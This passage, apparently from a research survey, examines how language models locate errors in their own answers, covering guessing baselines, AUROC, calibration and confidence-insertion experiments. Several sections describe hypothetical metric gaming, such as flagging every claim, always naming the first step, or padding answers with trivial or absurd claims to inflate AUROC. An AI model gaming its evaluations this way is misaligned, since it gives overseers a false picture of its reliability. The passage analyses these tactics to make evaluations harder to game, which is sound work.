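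These results come from models of at most 120 billion parameters, and Samanta and colleagues leave larger models to future work. A search in December 2026 found no figures for the precision or recall with which the strongest current models flag errors in their own answers.

### Telling the model that there is an error

When a checker had already found the answer wrong, the prompt stated that at least one step contained an error and required the model to name exactly one. The model therefore didn't have to detect whether there was an error. It never saw a correct solution, so it couldn't raise a false alarm, and it couldn't miss an error by replying that every step was correct. In the version without a checker, the prompt stated only that the model's own check had found the answer likely to be wrong, and the model could reply that no step was faulty.

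A model forced to choose a step can also be right by chance. In a solution with n steps, a random guess is right with probability 1/n, which is 20 percent for five steps and 10 percent for ten. The typical solution in the experiment had between 5 and 10 steps, depending on the model that wrote it, so the same accuracy could be further above chance for one model than for another.

Srivatsa and colleagues measured this baseline on their two sets of student solutions. Random guessing found the first error in 18.3 percent of solutions to grade-school problems, which averaged about 6 steps, and in 9.5 percent of solutions to harder problems, which averaged about 13. GPT-4o scored 54.5 and 39.3 percent, or 36 and 30 points above guessing, so its lead shrank less on the harder set than its raw score did. Llama 3-70B scored 19.6 percent on the harder set, about twice the guessing rate.

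Random guessing is also a weak baseline when errors tend to occur in the same place. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents doing scientific work, has 116 runs that contain at least one error. It reports that always naming the first step, without reading the run, is right in 68.1 percent of them, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. This is partly because of the software that runs the agents, which usually makes their first real action a call to an outside tool. A model could score 60 percent, more than eight times the random rate, and still do worse than always naming the first step.

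### Good scores without locating anything

A model can catch every mistake in the biography by flagging all 20 claims, and it can reach 100 percent precision by flagging only one blatant mistake, such as a death date before the birth date. Neither policy requires the model to judge the doubtful cases.

| Flags on the biography | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
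| Claims 4, 9, 11 and 12 | 50% | 67% | 12% | 57% |
| All 20 claims | 15% | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| One blatant mistake | 100% | 33% | 0% | 50% |

A model that flags every claim gets a low F1 score here, but only because few of the claims are wrong. A model that flags only the blatant mistake loses little F1, although a reader could learn as much from a quick look.

A model can also easily get high specificity by flagging little. Min and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to mark the errors in another model's solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems. It left 98.9 percent of the tokens in error-free solutions unmarked, but its F1 on faulty solutions was 9.9 percent. After it was trained to detect errors, its specificity on error-free solutions fell to 94.8 percent, but its F1 on faulty ones rose to 63.6 percent.

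A model can raise its share of clean restarts by flagging errors too early. If it always names step 1, every restart is clean because it discards the whole solution and starts again. Random guessing also raises the share. If the first error in a ten-step solution is at step 4, a random guess names the right step 10 percent of the time but gives a clean restart 40 percent of the time. The lowest rate of clean restarts that Samanta and colleagues measured with numbered steps was 36 percent, and much of that may be due to chance.

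For this reason they also report the signed distance from the reference step to the step the model named. If the model names step 6 and the reference is step 4, the distance is +2. If the model always names step 1, the distances are mostly negative. For the larger models, the distances clustered around zero, so these models weren't getting clean restarts by naming early steps. The smaller models more often named a step that was too late.

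The distance between the step a model marks and the actual error can also show which mistakes are hard to place. In the student solutions that Srivatsa and colleagues used, models tended to place misunderstandings of the question much too late, perhaps because each step that follows from a misreading can look sound. The models placed errors involving missing or extra variables slightly too early.

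### Making the scores harder to game

One remedy is to fix the number of flags. If the model must flag exactly three claims in each biography, it can't flag all of them or stop after the one it is sure is wrong. When three claims are wrong, precision and recall are equal, and random flags would score 15 percent on both. But the number of mistakes varies between biographies. In a flawless biography, all three flags are false alarms, and in one with eight mistakes, they can catch at most three. A fixed number therefore tests whether the model can rank its claims by how doubtful they are, but not whether it can tell how many to flag.

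A test of whether a model can locate errors must include some answers that contain none. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses a medical test set of 450 chains of reasoning, half unaltered and half with an injected error. It scores models as ProcessBench does, by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. A model that always names step 1 as the error scores 0, because it gets every correct solution wrong.

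Even this score needs a guessing baseline. Suppose 68.1 percent of first errors are at the first step, as in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, and a model flips a coin to choose between "no error" and "step 1". It would be right on about 50 percent of the correct solutions and 34 percent of the faulty ones, for a harmonic mean of about 41 percent. The most useful baseline is the best score a model could get without reading the solutions, which can be far higher than that of a random guess.

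### Training on the model's own locations

If a model's guesses about its errors carry information, they should be useful for training it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tried this with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. Standard training on problems with checkable answers rewards or penalises a whole solution according to its final answer. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 8, the training discourages all ten steps, including the seven good ones.

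The method starts with a failed solution. The model names the first wrong step, and the prompt again states that there is one. The model then writes four new continuations from just before that step. If some succeed and others fail, the difference must come from the new text, because all four share the same beginning. Training adjusts the model only on that new text. The model also writes four complete solutions in the usual way.

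The researchers give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Let p be the share of points in the model's solutions where a different next step would considerably improve the outcome. In their analysis, restarting at random points requires on the order of 1/p² times as many samples as restarting only at those points. If p is one in five, that is roughly 25 times as many. The analysis assumes that the model finds these points without error, which it does not do in practice.

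Training on 400 olympiad problems with restarts at self-located errors gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks for the 14-billion-parameter model and on 6 of 10 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training with random restarts did about as well as standard training. The 7-billion model improved from 45.4 to 54.5 percent on physics questions, but the 14-billion model fell from 26.0 to 25.5 percent on olympiad problems, the kind it had trained on.

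On programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model reached the same pass rates two to three times faster with self-located restarts than with either alternative. However, one pass through the problems took about 1.5 times as long as with standard training. Training and evaluation used the same problems with different code tests, so this result concerns how fast the model learned those problems.

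Samanta and colleagues then compared the 7-billion-parameter model's error locations on the programming problems with those of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the restarts were clean. At least one of the four continuations succeeded after 28.7 percent of clean restarts and 16.3 percent of the others. In 98 percent of cases the model had replied with only a step number, so it didn't work out its answer in writing.

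Training did not reward the choice of step, so it did not directly encourage the model to game that choice. But the position of the chosen steps could explain part of their advantage over random restarts. The model mostly chose steps in the early middle of its solutions, while the random restarts were spread evenly. Always restarting about a third of the way through might give some of the same benefit, but the study did not test this.

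### How much a location hint helps

A flag can also serve as a hint for a second attempt. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to mathematics problems and let it try up to three more times. The hints were either the true error spans, as labelled by stronger models, or the output of a separate detector with 8 billion parameters.

| Information given | Corrected on the first try | Corrected within three tries |
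|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs, from the detector | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens, from the detector | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| True error spans | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Min and colleagues emphasise that the detector's hints achieved 98 percent of the correction rate that the true locations did. But telling the model only that its answer was wrong achieved 83 percent of that rate. Compared with telling it only that, giving the true locations added just 3.4 percentage points within three tries. On the first try, the true locations added 5.9 points and the detector's token-level hints added 2.9.

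In the PaLM 2 experiment, giving the true location of the mistake helped considerably more, by 7 to 24 points over a random location. The puzzles there were simple, so PaLM 2 could often get a step right on a new attempt. A model that fails a hard mathematics problem may lack the idea it needs, and being told which line is wrong doesn't provide it. PaLM 2 also continued from a text with the mistake removed, whereas GPT-4o-mini was shown its entire wrong solution with the suspect parts marked. A low repair rate is therefore weak evidence that a model flagged the wrong places.

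## Ranking parts of an answer by the model's confidence

A flag only marks part of an answer as suspect or not, but an evaluator can score every part using the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. The evaluator can then rank the parts from most to least suspect and check whether the wrong ones come first. This doesn't require asking the model anything further, but it does require access to the probabilities, which not every company provides.

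### Suspicion scores from token probabilities

The simplest suspicion score for a token is its negative log-probability, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token it wrote. A token with probability 1 scores 0, and less likely tokens score higher. For example, after "She was born in", "Vienna" with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.51, and "Graz" with a probability of 0.2 scores 1.61.

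Another score is entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If one token has all the probability, the entropy H is 0. If four tokens have 0.25 each, H is ln 4, or about 1.39, whichever one the software picks.

A high score can mean that the model is unsure of a fact, or only that the sentence has several good continuations. After "In Graz she", a model might give a probability of 0.25 each to "lived", "worked", "taught" and "studied", all of which could be true. After "She died in", it might give 0.25 each to four different years, of which at most one is right. Negative log-probability and entropy are 1.39 in both cases.

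Semantic entropy is a score designed to remove this ambiguity, though it takes more computation. The model answers the same question several times, a second program groups the answers by meaning, and the evaluator calculates the entropy over the groups. Different wordings of the same answer therefore don't count as uncertainty.

Averaging the token scores of a whole answer can hide a short error, while the least likely token may just be a rare word used correctly. As a compromise, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, score each word by the average probability of its tokens, average the scores of each pair of neighbouring words, and pick the pair with the lowest average.

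In "She notably studied under Anton Weiss", for instance, the six words might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.85, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. The least likely word is "notably", which is unusual but not a mistake. The least likely pair of adjacent words is "Anton Weiss", with an average probability of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for "notably studied". The sentence's suspicion score is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, and the method identifies the teacher's name as the most suspect part.

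### AUROC as a count of pairs

AUROC compares every wrong part with every correct part. It is the share of these pairs in which the wrong part has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting as half. The biography has 3 wrong claims and 17 correct ones, giving 51 pairs. The wrong claims ranked first, fourth and tenth by suspicion score.

| Rank of the wrong claim | Correct claims ranked below it | Correct claims ranked above it |
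|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 9 |

The AUROC is 42 out of 51, or 0.82.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of a system that is 100 percent confident whenever it is right and 99 percent confident whenever it is wrong. Its scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, even though every answer it gives with 99 percent confidence is wrong.

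AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, but precision does, as the flags on the biography showed. To turn a ranking into flags, someone has to choose a threshold, which fixes a recall r and a false positive rate f. Let p now stand for the share of parts that are wrong. The flagged wrong parts then make up a share pr of the whole text, and the flagged correct parts make up (1 − p)f, so

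precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, a detector with a recall of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent flags 35 of the wrong claims and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its precision is 27 percent, because 35 of its 130 flags are right. For half of its flags to be right at the same error rate and recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to 3.7 percent.

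### Pooled and within-answer scores

Researchers usually calculate AUROC over many answers at once. Most of the pairs then compare a wrong part of one answer with a correct part of another, and a model can get those right without locating anything. Here is a model that writes two biographies and gives every claim within a biography the same score:

| Biography | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Suspicion score of every claim |
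|---|---|---|---|
| Famous painter | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Obscure painter | 1 | 9 | 0.8 |

Within each biography, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the claims from both biographies gives 10 wrong and 10 correct claims, which form 100 pairs. In 81 of these pairs, the wrong claim is about the obscure painter, the correct claim is about the famous one, and the wrong claim has the higher score. One pair is in the wrong order. The other 18 are ties, which count as half each, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

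This model is less confident when it writes about obscure people, and it is also less accurate about them. Its confidence could help an editor decide which biography to check first, but not which claims to check within it.

To test whether a model can locate its mistakes within an answer, an evaluator has to calculate AUROC separately for each answer and then average the results. An answer that is entirely right or entirely wrong has no pairs of right and wrong parts to compare, so it is excluded, and the average doesn't show whether the model can recognise a flawless answer. Cues such as position can still raise the average, as Theron's ranking of steps by position showed.

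### What token confidence finds

Two studies used token probabilities to look for errors in RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked the spans that the documents contradict or don't support.

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (July 2025), Snel and Oh asked where in such a span the uncertainty lies. They recovered the token probabilities for responses by Mistral 7B and three Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The marked spans had a median length of six to eight tokens, depending on the model. Entropy distinguished the first tokens of these spans from unmarked tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens, every score they tried had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5.

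If a model invents a teacher called Anton Weiss, many names are plausible at the start, but once it has written "Anton We", the rest is nearly certain. A low suspicion score in the middle of a false name therefore shows only that the token fits the text before it.

However, the 0.8 may overstate how well entropy detects errors, because the model also has to choose how to begin a correct name, while most tokens in ordinary text continue something already begun. Snel and Oh checked that the pattern didn't appear in unmarked text grouped by its position in the response, but a stricter test would compare the first tokens of invented names with those of correct ones.

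They calculated AUROC both across all responses pooled together and within each response. The pattern was the same, but the within-response scores for first tokens varied widely. We would expect some variation because a response may contain only one or two marked spans.

The first token is also informative in short answers. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer factual questions and measured the entropy at the first token of each answer, using the 100 most likely candidates. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Sampling ten more answers and measuring how many agreed in meaning gave 0.79, and asking the models to state their confidence gave 0.70. Gabriel and Wang compared one score per answer across questions, so part of the 0.82 may come from telling hard questions from easy ones.

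Qiao and colleagues used Llama-2 models to test whether low confidence shows where the errors are in 411 faulty RAGTruth responses. The least confident pair of words overlapped a marked error in 14.3 percent of the responses, and at least one of the three least confident pairs did in 35.5 percent. The single least likely token was inside a marked error in only 1.0 percent, so it was nearly always unexpected but correct text.

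The chosen pair overlapped little with the marked errors. The number of tokens they shared, divided by the number of tokens in either, averaged 1.4 percent. That average counts misses as zero. Among hits alone, the overlap was about 10 percent, which is low partly because two words can't cover a long error. Qiao and colleagues present the chosen pair as supporting evidence about an error's location, not as an exact boundary.

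The method distinguished faulty responses from sound ones with a pooled AUROC of 0.587, compared with 0.473 for the average over all tokens. But when Qiao and colleagues compared only responses of similar length from the same task and model, the faulty one had the higher score in 52.3 percent of pairs. Much of the method's small advantage over guessing therefore came from differences in response length, task and model.

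Two examples show when the method works and when it fails. One response contained the unsupported claim that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War. The method picked out "opposed Indian" and ranked the response as more suspicious than 99.9 percent of comparable ones, while the average over all tokens put it at only the 39.5th percentile. Another response included instructions for cooking hard-boiled eggs in the oven that weren't in the source passages. The model wrote the instructions confidently, and both scores ranked the response among the least suspicious 1 percent.

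Confident errors like this one generally went undetected. At a threshold that flagged 10 percent of the sound responses, lowest span confidence caught 9.4 percent of the faulty responses with high average confidence, about as many as random flagging would have caught.

### Errors that a model repeats

Some confident errors persist however often the model is asked the same question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. In one example, the model named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, a mistake that also appears on many websites. The correct answer is magnesium.

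Tan and colleagues then tested four detection methods on trivia and science questions, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets. P(True) is again the probability the model assigns to its answer being true.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
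| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses on these errors largely because of how they are defined. The researchers selected them because the samples agreed, so a method that relies on disagreement can't detect them. It can even do worse than guessing, because samples disagree on some correct answers. The drop for token probability and P(True) is more informative, since neither uses agreement between samples.

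Probes detected these self-consistent errors best, but they also did worse on them than on other errors. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states as it processed the same answer improved detection. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879 when the second model was Llama 3.1-70B. Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Even Qwen2.5-14B, from the same model family, repeated only 28.7 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on the science questions.

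Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. A larger share of a strong model's errors may therefore be undetectable from its confidence.

### Comparing models that make different mistakes

Comparing models by AUROC is hard because a weak model may make many wild guesses, which are easy to rank as suspicious, while a strong model may make only a few confident mistakes. The strong model could then get a lower AUROC even if it assessed any given claim at least as well as the weak model.

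Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare people's confidence, and they address it with signal detection theory. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies around a higher average for positive sentences than for negative ones. A participant answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′:

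d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of positive sentences the participant calls positive, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative sentences they call positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A hit rate of 84 percent gives about 1 and a false alarm rate of 16 percent gives about −1, so d′ is about 2.

Confidence draws on the same evidence, so the further the evidence is from the cut-off, the more confident the participant should be. Someone with a higher d′ therefore gets a higher AUROC without being any better at using the evidence to judge their own answers. If two unbiased participants both use all their evidence, the one with a d′ of 1 answers 69 percent of the questions correctly and has an AUROC of 0.66, while the one with a d′ of 2 answers 84 percent correctly and has an AUROC of 0.80.

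Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal participant, who used all the evidence, would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 for both participants above. If the participant with a d′ of 2 had an AUROC of only 0.66, the meta-d′ would be about 1 and the efficiency 0.5.

Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so they used much, but not all, of the available evidence.

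AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, Mistral had a higher efficiency on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC, because Mistral's task was harder for it.

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ doesn't work for open questions, where the model isn't choosing between two answers. Applying the two-choice method to these questions means calculating both values from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps their ratio near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli (2026) initially used the ratio on open questions in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but later withdrew it.

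Cacioli instead measured the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes. The measure runs from 0, when confidence carries no information, to 1, when it fully determines whether the answer is right. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 and ranked them in the same order.

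Those results also changed when Cacioli corrected the labels. The original scoring program often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's. With the faulty labels, the least accurate model seemed to have the most informative confidence, and the most accurate model the least informative. After the correction, the model ranked first for informativeness fell to third, and on a second set of questions accuracy and informativeness had no rank correlation.

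Both studies score whole answers. Measuring a model's efficiency at locating errors would require something like a two-way judgement on each part of a text, with enough trials to estimate d′. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 per task.

### Training a model to know what it knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the ability by training. They made copies of a model with small random changes, scored each copy, and adjusted the model toward the copies that scored well. Each copy answered trivia questions and, in separate conversations, said whether it knew the answers. It earned one point for a correct answer and one for correctly judging whether it would be right. As in Damani and colleagues' training, the reward for correct answers removed the incentive to make mistakes on purpose.

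AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.60 to about 0.75. The researchers asked the model whether it knew the answer and computed the suspicion score from its probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Becoming more likely to say "No" to every question wouldn't produce this gain, because the questions would stay in the same order.

The gain is still hard to interpret because the model's accuracy also rose, from 36 to 51 percent, so the mistakes it had to recognise after training were not the same as before. The 1.5-billion-parameter version gives cleaner evidence because its accuracy hardly changed. Park and colleagues scored its yes-or-no replies with a version of d′ that compares how often the model claimed to know the answer to questions it got right (the hit rate) with how often it did so for questions it got wrong (the false alarm rate). Its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93.

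The improvement also carried over to a format that Park and colleagues hadn't used in training, in which the 3-billion-parameter model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. The share of questions on which its choice matched whether it knew the answer rose from 60 to 78 percent.

The researchers tested whether the training had only taught the models which trivia questions are generally hard. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model half of a set of facts about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. General difficulty can't easily explain this rise, because the model could know only the invented facts it had been taught. It may have recognised questions it had seen before, which would still be information about its own training.

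The gain suggests that the models had usable information about what they knew but barely expressed it in their original replies. It doesn't show that they can find the wrong part of an answer, because they judged whole questions in a conversation that didn't contain their answer.

Park and colleagues also report that the trained 3-billion-parameter model had a d′ of 1.02, higher than that of much larger models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which had 0.68. Gemini claimed to know about 97 percent of the questions it got right and 88 percent of those it got wrong. But it got only 7 percent of the questions wrong, and those may have been unusually hard to recognise as mistakes. This version of d′ doesn't correct for such differences, so the comparison can't show that the small model is better at recognising its own mistakes.

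### Raising AUROC without finding more errors

The choice of test material can raise a pooled AUROC. Qiao and colleagues also tried averaging confidence within each sentence and scoring each response by its lowest sentence average. The AUROC was 0.54 on question answering, 0.54 on summaries and 0.60 on descriptions written from data, but 0.67 when all the responses were pooled. Pooling can give a higher AUROC than any single task when the tasks differ in both their error rates and their typical scores. A developer could therefore raise a pooled AUROC by adding very easy questions, which the model answers confidently and nearly always correctly.

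A model can also raise its AUROC by changing what it writes, even when the evaluator scores each answer separately. It could add 20 trivial truths to the biography, such as that its subject had two parents, and give them the lowest suspicion scores. Or it could add three absurd claims and give them the highest.

| Biography | Pairs | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 42 | 0.82 |
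| With 20 trivial truths | 111 | 102 | 0.92 |
| With 3 absurd claims | 102 | 93 | 0.91 |
| With both | 222 | 213 | 0.96 |

The same nine pairs are in the wrong order in every row. A reader working down the list still has to check 10 claims to find all three original mistakes when the trivial truths are added, but 13 when the absurd claims are added.

Obeso and colleagues score only names, dates and other specific details, which removes much of the filler but not the absurd claims. Having every model rank the parts of the same fixed text would keep models from adding either, but most of them would then be judging mistakes they didn't make.

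## Confidence stated for each step or line

A ranking shows a reader which parts of an answer to check first, but not when to stop checking. Deciding when to stop requires knowing how likely each part is to be wrong. A programmer would probably inspect a line with a 40 percent chance of being wrong and skip one with a 1 percent chance. One way to get these probabilities is to have the model state its confidence after every step, line or sentence.

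### Local calibration

Local calibration is how closely a model's confidence in the parts of an answer matches how often those parts are right. For example, 90 percent of the lines the model gives 90 percent confidence should be correct.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here n is the number of lines, p is the confidence in a line, and o is 1 if the line is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, but the score depends on how common errors are. If 98 percent of lines are right, a model that assigns 98 percent confidence to every line gets a Brier score of only 0.02.

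The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with that fixed guess. If b is the share of lines that are right, assigning b to every line gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), so

skill score = 1 − Brier score / [b(1 − b)]

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the fixed guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Expected calibration error measures only how closely confidence matches how often the lines are right. The evaluator sorts the lines into buckets by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent and 90 to 100 percent, and finds the gap in each bucket between the average confidence and the share of lines that are right. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of lines in each bucket.

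Suppose a program has ten lines, of which lines 4 and 7 are wrong. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to them.

| Confidence assigned | Brier score | Skill score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to every line | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% to every line | 0.196 | −0.23 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 50% to lines 4, 7 and 8, 90% to the rest | 0.082 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

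The first row has a calibration error of zero because 80 percent of the lines are right, but it doesn't help the programmer find the wrong ones. The third row narrows the search to three lines. Its calibration error is worse because only one of the three lines at 50 percent is right, while all seven at 90 percent are right.

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) calls the pattern in the first row "bucket collapse". It often appears when researchers rescale confidences to fit labelled examples. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a slope and an offset. If the original confidences carry almost no information, the best slope is close to zero, and every line gets a confidence near the average. When Gros and Devanbu rescaled the token probabilities of code written by GPT-4o, the calibration error by line fell from 0.29 to 0.01, but the skill score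 reached only 0.03.

The buckets are also unreliable when a model uses only a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers accounted for 78 to 92 percent of its replies. Gemini gave 100 for 68 percent of its answers, and only 79 percent of those were right. With so many answers at one value, moving a bucket's boundary slightly can change the calibration error a lot. The numbers still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88, but the study tested confidence in whole answers rather than in steps.

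### Confidence at the first wrong step

Theron tested whether stated confidence falls at the point where a model makes a mistake. Four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4) wrote 15,200 solutions to grade-school and intermediate mathematics problems. After each step, the model stated, as percentages, its confidence in that step and its confidence that every step so far was correct, which the prompt called "on-track".

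The analysis covers the 3,873 usable solutions to problems that a model solved only some of the time. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, located a first error in 2,017 of them.

| | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step confidence at the first wrong step | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Average on-track confidence at the first wrong step | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
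| Average on-track confidence in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| First wrong steps where on-track confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Matched correct steps with such a fall | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% |

The matched steps come from error-free solutions to the same problem and have the same step number. Only Llama's confidence fell at a noticeable share of errors, and it fell about half as often at correct steps.

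A model's confidence that its solution is still on track should fall as the solution gets longer. If each of four steps has a 95 percent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is 81 percent. But the models mostly repeated their confidence in the latest step. At the first error, Qwen's on-track confidence averaged 9 points higher than the product of its step confidences.

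### Comparing steps with the same number

To calculate AUROC, Theron labelled every step from the first error onward as off track. These labels suit the on-track percentage better than the step confidence, because a later step may reason correctly from the wrong result.

With these labels, step number alone strongly predicts errors. In a five-step solution that first goes wrong at step 3, ranking later steps as more suspicious places every step labeled wrong above every step labeled correct.

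Theron's control therefore compares each off-track step only with on-track steps that have the same step number, such as fourth steps with fourth steps. It then averages the results across step numbers, giving more weight to numbers that have more steps. With this control, ranking by step number would score exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

| Ranking | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
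| Step number alone, all steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| On-track confidence, all steps | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| On-track confidence, same step number | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Step number alone scores much higher than Llama's 0.60, which might look like a modest ability to notice errors without the control. The controlled scores may also be slightly too high, because the fourth steps come from different problems. A model that is less confident on hard problems could score above 0.5 without noticing where it went wrong.

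These results concern the percentages the models wrote. Phi-4 gave nearly every step 100 percent, so its numbers could hardly rank the steps, whatever information the model had internally. Theron did not test the token probabilities at the wrong steps, or show the models their partial solutions in a fresh conversation. The models may have been unable to recognise the errors, too committed to their own reasoning, or unable to express doubt as a percentage. The last explanation is plausible because the probes Goel and colleagues used detected planted errors that stated confidence missed.

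### Inserting doubt

Theron also tested whether the models would respond to low confidence if someone else supplied it. Theron cut faulty solutions off just after the first wrong step, wrote in new confidence figures, and had the model continue each one eight times. Both figures were 95 percent in one condition and 10 percent in another. Nothing in the text explained what was wrong.

Theron did the same with error-free solutions to see how much damage a false alarm would do. The table shows how often the continuation reached the right answer.

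| Model | After a wrong step, 95% → 10% | Gain | After correct steps, 95% → 10% | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.2% → 27.5% | 6.3 points | 92.6% → 89.1% | 3.5 points |
| Llama | 10.6% → 20.8% | 10.2 points | 81.8% → 68.8% | 13.0 points |
| Mistral | 4.7% → 8.4% | 3.7 points | 69.7% → 62.1% | 7.6 points |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 22.5 points | 93.8% → 75.7% | 18.1 points |

The figures for Phi-4 are the least certain because they rest on only 25 faulty and 18 error-free beginnings. The model solved most problems too reliably for those problems to be useful here.

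Telling the models in a plain sentence that the step contained an error worked better than giving them a low confidence figure, and raised the correction rate to between 13 and 43 percent. In three of the models, the low figure worked almost as well when the prompt also told them to re-examine earlier steps whenever on-track confidence was below 50 percent. With that instruction, Llama used words such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 92 percent of its continuations after wrong steps and in the same share after correct ones. It was evidently reacting to the number rather than checking whether the doubt was justified, and the harm rose from 13.0 to 22.8 points.

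### How often a flag must be right

These gains and losses determine how precise a flag has to be before acting on it helps. Suppose a monitor flags steps with precision π, and the software inserts a 10 percent confidence at each flagged step. A share π of the flags fall on real errors, where the chance of a right answer rises by the gain G. The remaining 1 − π fall on correct steps, where it falls by the harm H. The average change per flag is

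πG − (1 − π)H

This is positive when

π > H / (H + G)

For Llama the threshold is 13.0 / (13.0 + 10.2), or 56 percent. At that precision, 56 of every 100 flags would fall on real errors and add about 5.7 right answers, while the other 44 would lose about 5.7. The threshold is 36 percent for Qwen, 45 percent for Phi-4 and 67 percent for Mistral.

Llama's own drops in confidence fall far short of its threshold. If one step in ten were a first error, and the rates in the earlier table held for all steps, 0.87 percent of steps would be first errors with a drop of 10 points or more, and 3.69 percent would be false alarms. Drops of that size would therefore have a precision of 19 percent.

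The real thresholds may be higher than Theron's. Theron measured the gain from doubt against an inserted confidence figure of 95 percent, but without a monitor the model would continue from its own figure. When Llama did so, it recovered from 13.4 percent of its errors, which would make the gain 7.4 points instead of 10.2. If the harm stayed the same, the threshold would be 64 percent.

False alarms also accumulate over a solution. A monitor that flags 5 percent of correct steps has only a 77 percent chance of reaching an error at step 6 without a false alarm. The formula covers a single flag and assumes that a correct flag lands exactly on the first wrong step, so it gives a minimum requirement for a monitor that checks every step.

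### Confidence for lines of code

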